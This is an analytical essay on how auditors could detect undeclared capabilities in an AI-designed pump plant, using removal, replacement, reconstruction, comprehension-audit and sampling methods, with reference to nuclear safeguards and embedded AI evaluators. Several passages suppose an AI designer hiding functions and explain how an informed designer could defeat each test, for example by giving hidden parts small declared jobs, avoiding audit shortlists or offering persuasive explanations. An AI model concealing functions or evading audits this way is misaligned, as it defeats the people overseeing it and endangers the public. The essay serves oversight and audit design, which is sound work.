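Auditors can look for unused capabilities in a simulation. They first run the simulated plant as declared and record its output, say 400 pumps a week. Then they delete one part, run the simulation again, put the part back and go on to the next. If *Q* is the output with every part in place and *Q*₋ᵢ is the output without part *i*, the part is unexplained when

*Q*₋ᵢ ≥ *Q*.

The plant still makes 400 pumps a week without the clamp, so the clamp is the auditors' first suspicious part. But the plant also makes 400 without its fire alarms, relief valves and spare motors. Auditors therefore have to repeat the runs with fires, power cuts and worn tools, and count safety and product quality as part of the declared output. If 1,500 parts make no difference on a normal day and 1,400 of them matter on some kind of bad day, people have to examine the remaining 100, including the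 clamp.

Deleting one part at a time can miss parts that have backups. If either of two identical motors can run the line, deleting one has no effect, but deleting both stops it. Auditors could delete parts in pairs, but 10,000 parts form about 50 million pairs. If each run takes a second, one computer can test all the single parts in under three hours but would need about 19 months for the pairs.

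The other four hidden parts pass. Output falls without the lathe because the lathe cuts pump housings, even if it also cuts other things. Any part that serves both the declared purpose and a hidden one passes, because the test measures only whether pump production needs the part. A designer who expected the test could give every hidden part a small declared job. For example, the designer could run a sensor cable through the clamp so that the line stops if the clamp is removed.

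### Replacement by a plain part

Next, the auditors can check whether pumps need everything a part can do. In the simulation, they replace each unusual part with a standard catalogue item of the same type and size, whose capabilities engineers already know. If output stays the same, the owner has to explain the original part's extra capabilities.

The balancing machine fails this test because its very high speed contributes nothing to the declared output. An ordinary machine balances impellers just as well. The American "specially designed" rule involves a similar comparison.

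An unusual part may have an innocent explanation. The AI system may have chosen the faster machine because it was cheaper that month, and a complete log would show the prices. The test can also miss a suspicious part in a tightly optimised plant. If the neighbouring machines are tuned to the original part, any substitute will lower output, and the original will look necessary. Replacing whole groups of machines at once would reduce this problem.

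The lathe passes because it is already a plain part. The transformer also passes, because a catalogue transformer of the same size would supply just as much power.

### Comparing the building with the drawings

The removal and replacement tests are reliable only to the extent that the simulation matches the real plant, so somebody has to compare the two. The IAEA has done this for decades and calls it design information verification. According to its safeguards manual, quoted by Durst and colleagues, inspectors should provide assurance that a plant "has been designed for its declared purpose", identify ways it could be misused, and make sure that no undeclared activities can take place there.

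The largest test of the method was at Rokkasho in northern Japan, at a plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel a year. Inspectors followed construction from the excavations to check that the basements contained no undeclared rooms. They visited about every three months at first, then monthly once workers began installing pipes and vessels. From 2002 they used a laser scanner that mapped rooms to within a millimetre, so they could detect changes by comparing scans.

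Even so, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that inspectors could not verify every relevant design feature. They checked the most important features in full and others at random, some at a low rate. Just under 100 vessels mattered for safeguards. Inspectors fully observed three calibration runs for the most important of these and relied on the operator's measurements for the least important. They also re-checked a random selection of features just before workers permanently sealed the radioactive areas.

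A laser scan of the pump plant before the walls are closed would show the extra branch on the coolant pipe. A later scan might miss it, because the laser can't pass through solid objects. Durst and colleagues say inspectors still needed better tools for detecting concealed pipes. They also recommend more training in reading engineering drawings, which suggests that some inspectors found even declared equipment hard to follow.

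Auditors therefore need access during construction, and preferably during design. At Tokai, an older Japanese plant, the IAEA had little or no say in the early design, and its first attempts to add safeguards later were unusable or inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of the finished AI model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

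The comparison finds only departures from the drawings. The clamp and the transformer are exactly where the drawings put them.

### Reconstruction by a second team

Auditors can judge whether the drawings suit the declared purpose by having a second team design its own plant. The team receives the declared output, the site and the list of raw materials, but not the original design. The auditors then compare the two plants' floor space, machine hours and power supply.

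The second team finds that a pump plant of this size needs about 2 megawatts, but the transformer supplies 4. The owner may have planned to expand, but someone now has to show the auditors the plan. The team could also work out what each part is for from the original design with the functions left blank, and auditors could then compare its answers with the register.

This step is probably the most expensive, and it produces many false alarms because two good engineers seldom design the same plant. It works best for totals, which vary less between designs than layouts do. The team should include people who know the pump business, since weapons experts working without specialists in the declared product misjudged Al Hakam. The team should also avoid using the AI model that designed the plant, because a copy of that model might choose the same oversized transformer for the same unstated reason.

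The second team needs a lathe too, so the original lathe passes again.

### Questions to the people responsible

The auditors can also question the people who approved the design. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a formal way to do this at companies that use AI to develop AI. Auditors choose and study a piece of work, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect, and the auditors give credit only for what staff understood when they approved the work.

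The proposal has three tiers of understanding:

| Tier | What it covers at an AI company | A possible equivalent at the pump plant |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the work was done | What each production line does and could make |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | What the simulations showed |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does | Why an unfamiliar shape works better than a conventional one |

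The limited tier makes the standard achievable, because nobody has to explain more than the industry knows. At a plant, it would also create a loophole, because a designer could hide a function in a shape that nobody is expected to explain.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team fills the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as though the team had failed. At the pump plant, the equivalent would be not being allowed to open the production line.

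A manager who says only that the AI system chose the transformer would fail, but one who knows about the second line could pass by describing a plan to expand the pump business. An honest manager could also pass by explaining the pump line perfectly, if the AI system had never mentioned the storeroom. The method therefore exposes neglect much more reliably than deception, and Bodkin and colleagues present it mainly as a defence against a general loss of understanding.

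They have some evidence that such a loss is under way. In a study of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell between early 2024 and mid-2026, to 36 per cent of their earlier level for code changes with traceable AI use and to 46 per cent for other changes. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and the decline was nearly as large where the researchers detected no AI use. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with such audits, that the grading criteria are immature, and that few outside organisations have the necessary expertise.

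### What a sample can find

Computers can run the removal test on every part, but people have to inspect the pipes and check the explanations, and they have time for only some of them. Suppose the auditors examine a random 5 per cent of the plant, or 500 parts. Each hidden part has a 95 per cent chance of being left out, so the chance of including at least one of the five is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to examine about 45 per cent of the parts, or 4,500. The share is the same for the plant with 50,000 design decisions, because it depends on the number of hidden items and hardly at all on the size of the plant.

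| Parts with an undeclared function | Chance that a 5% sample includes one | Share needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

Random samples are good at finding common problems. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5 per cent of a company's work would fail a comprehension audit, 90 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. But 90 random checks at the pump plant would have only a 4 per cent chance of including any of the five hidden parts.

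The auditors also have to recognise a hidden function when they see one. If they examine a share *f* of the parts and recognise each hidden function they see with probability *r*, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)⁵. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors fully identified flaws in sabotaged research 17 per cent of the time. With *r* = 0.17, auditors who examined all 10,000 parts would have only a 61 per cent chance of finding any hidden function. Flaws in research records may be harder or easier to recognise than odd machine parts, so 17 per cent is only an illustration. But if *r* is below about 0.45, the chance of finding a hidden function stays below 95 per cent even if the auditors examine every part.

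Auditors can do much better by choosing which parts to check. They might shortlist parts that touch the product, that did badly in the removal or replacement test, or that the AI system changed after the last review. Suppose a shortlist of 1,000 parts includes four of the five hidden ones. If the auditors use their 500 checks on a random half of the shortlist, the chance of checking at least one hidden part is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent.

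A designer who knows how auditors compile the shortlist can keep all five parts off it, which reduces the chance of detection to zero if the auditors check only the shortlist. If they use 400 checks on the shortlist and 100 on the other 9,000 parts, the chance of detection is about 87 per cent against a designer who doesn't know the selection rule and 5 per cent against one who does. Random checks are therefore weak protection against an informed designer, and keeping the rule secret and changing it often is more important. Random checks are still worth making because, unlike a hand-picked sample, they show how accurate the register is overall.

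### How much access auditors need

The access auditors need depends on whether they expect mistakes or lies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What could still escape the auditors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of tests and selected documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
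| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

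Brundage and colleagues recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a search for five deliberately hidden parts would need at least the third level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. A factory may be somewhat easier to audit than an AI company because inspectors can weigh its supplies and walk through its rooms, but the comparison suggests that the pump-plant audit would be long and expensive.

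AI companies began giving outsiders more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have employee-like access. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors.

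The access at OpenAI is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six people to spend four months examining whether models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research did obtain the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Auditors of a plant would need that right too, so that when an audit found nothing, readers could tell whether the auditors had been prevented from looking.

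Reviewers with close access can reach independent conclusions. After reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from that July's models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Two rules for unexplained parts

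Some parts of the pump plant will probably remain unexplained after every step of the audit. A regulator could allow them unless there is another reason for suspicion, much as American export guidance lets a seller proceed when there is no red flag. Or it could refuse to let the plant open until the owner explains or replaces them, as with the hold that Bodkin and colleagues propose for missed meetings. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without a good reason.

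The number of errors under each rule depends on how many harmless plants contain unexplained parts. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 AI-designed plants are harmful. Nine of the harmful plants and 40 per cent of the harmless ones have unexplained parts. Of these, auditors find further grounds for suspicion at three harmful plants and 20 harmless ones.

| | Allow unless suspicious | Refuse until explained |
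|---|---|---|
| Harmless plants held up | 20 | 396 |
| Harmful plants stopped | 3 | 9 |
| Harmful plants opened | 7 | 1 |

The rules differ over 382 plants, of which six, or 1.6 per cent, are harmful. Refusing to open one of these plants is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the plant is harmful, *s* is the chance that refusal prevents the harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of refusal. If refusal works half the time and costs $5 million in delays and lost output, the harm has to exceed about $640 million. A nuclear or chemical weapon could easily do that much damage, but a badly made pump could not. It therefore makes sense to refuse unexplained parts that could contribute to a weapon and to allow most others, although auditors can separate the two groups only for harms they already know about.

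Refusal does more damage when trade secrets are involved, because the parts hardest to explain may be the ones a competitor would most like to copy. Nuclear inspectors have ways to limit this damage. At Rokkasho, the most sensitive design information could stay on site under both IAEA and Japanese state seals. Inspectors could often verify a secret feature indirectly, by watching a test or checking the equipment around it.

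Such arrangements protect the owner but leave the public dependent on the auditors' word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material, but outside experts can't check that material themselves.

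Owners who would rather not explain a part can replace it with a plain one and accept the loss of performance, which the replacement test has already measured for each part. If 100 plain replacements each cut output by 0.05 per cent, the plant loses about 5 per cent of its output, and perhaps more if the original parts were tuned to work together. A competitor in a country with a laxer rule would avoid that loss. Bodkin and colleagues expect similar pressure on AI companies to weaken comprehension audits, and consider a legal requirement that applies to all the companies the strongest remedy.

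Companies have little reason to keep their designs understandable if regulators allow unexplained parts. If regulators refuse such parts, companies will ask their AI systems for simpler designs and better records, but also for persuasive explanations, which auditors would have to test by removing and replacing the parts.

### After the plant opens

Neither rule affects the lathe, because its declared explanation is true. Auditors can discover that it also makes casings only by monitoring the plant's operation through alloy balances, electricity meters and unannounced visits.

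A plant with no hidden parts can also become harmful if a new owner or manager finds another use for it, as happened at the Al Dawrah vaccine plant. Draft 2026 UK regulations address this for nuclear facilities. An operator that changes a facility's purpose would have to submit a preliminary design as soon as it decides on the change, the final design at least 200 days before the change begins, and a description of the facility as built. That timetable suits building work, but the change at an automated pump plant might consist of a new control program that takes a minute to install.

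Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The pump plant's approval could lapse when a new alloy arrives, when somebody changes what a machine can make, or when the auditors lose access to the meters. Somebody would then have to act promptly, which BIS often failed to do after its end-use checks.

Inspectors already have good tools for detecting physical changes. At Onkalo, a Finnish repository for spent nuclear fuel, they make precise scans of each new stretch of tunnel and later walk through with a mobile scanner to look for differences, as Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification*. The same method would reveal a second production line in the pump plant's storeroom but not new cutting instructions for the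 lathe, so auditors would also have to compare the plant's control programs with the copies they approved.
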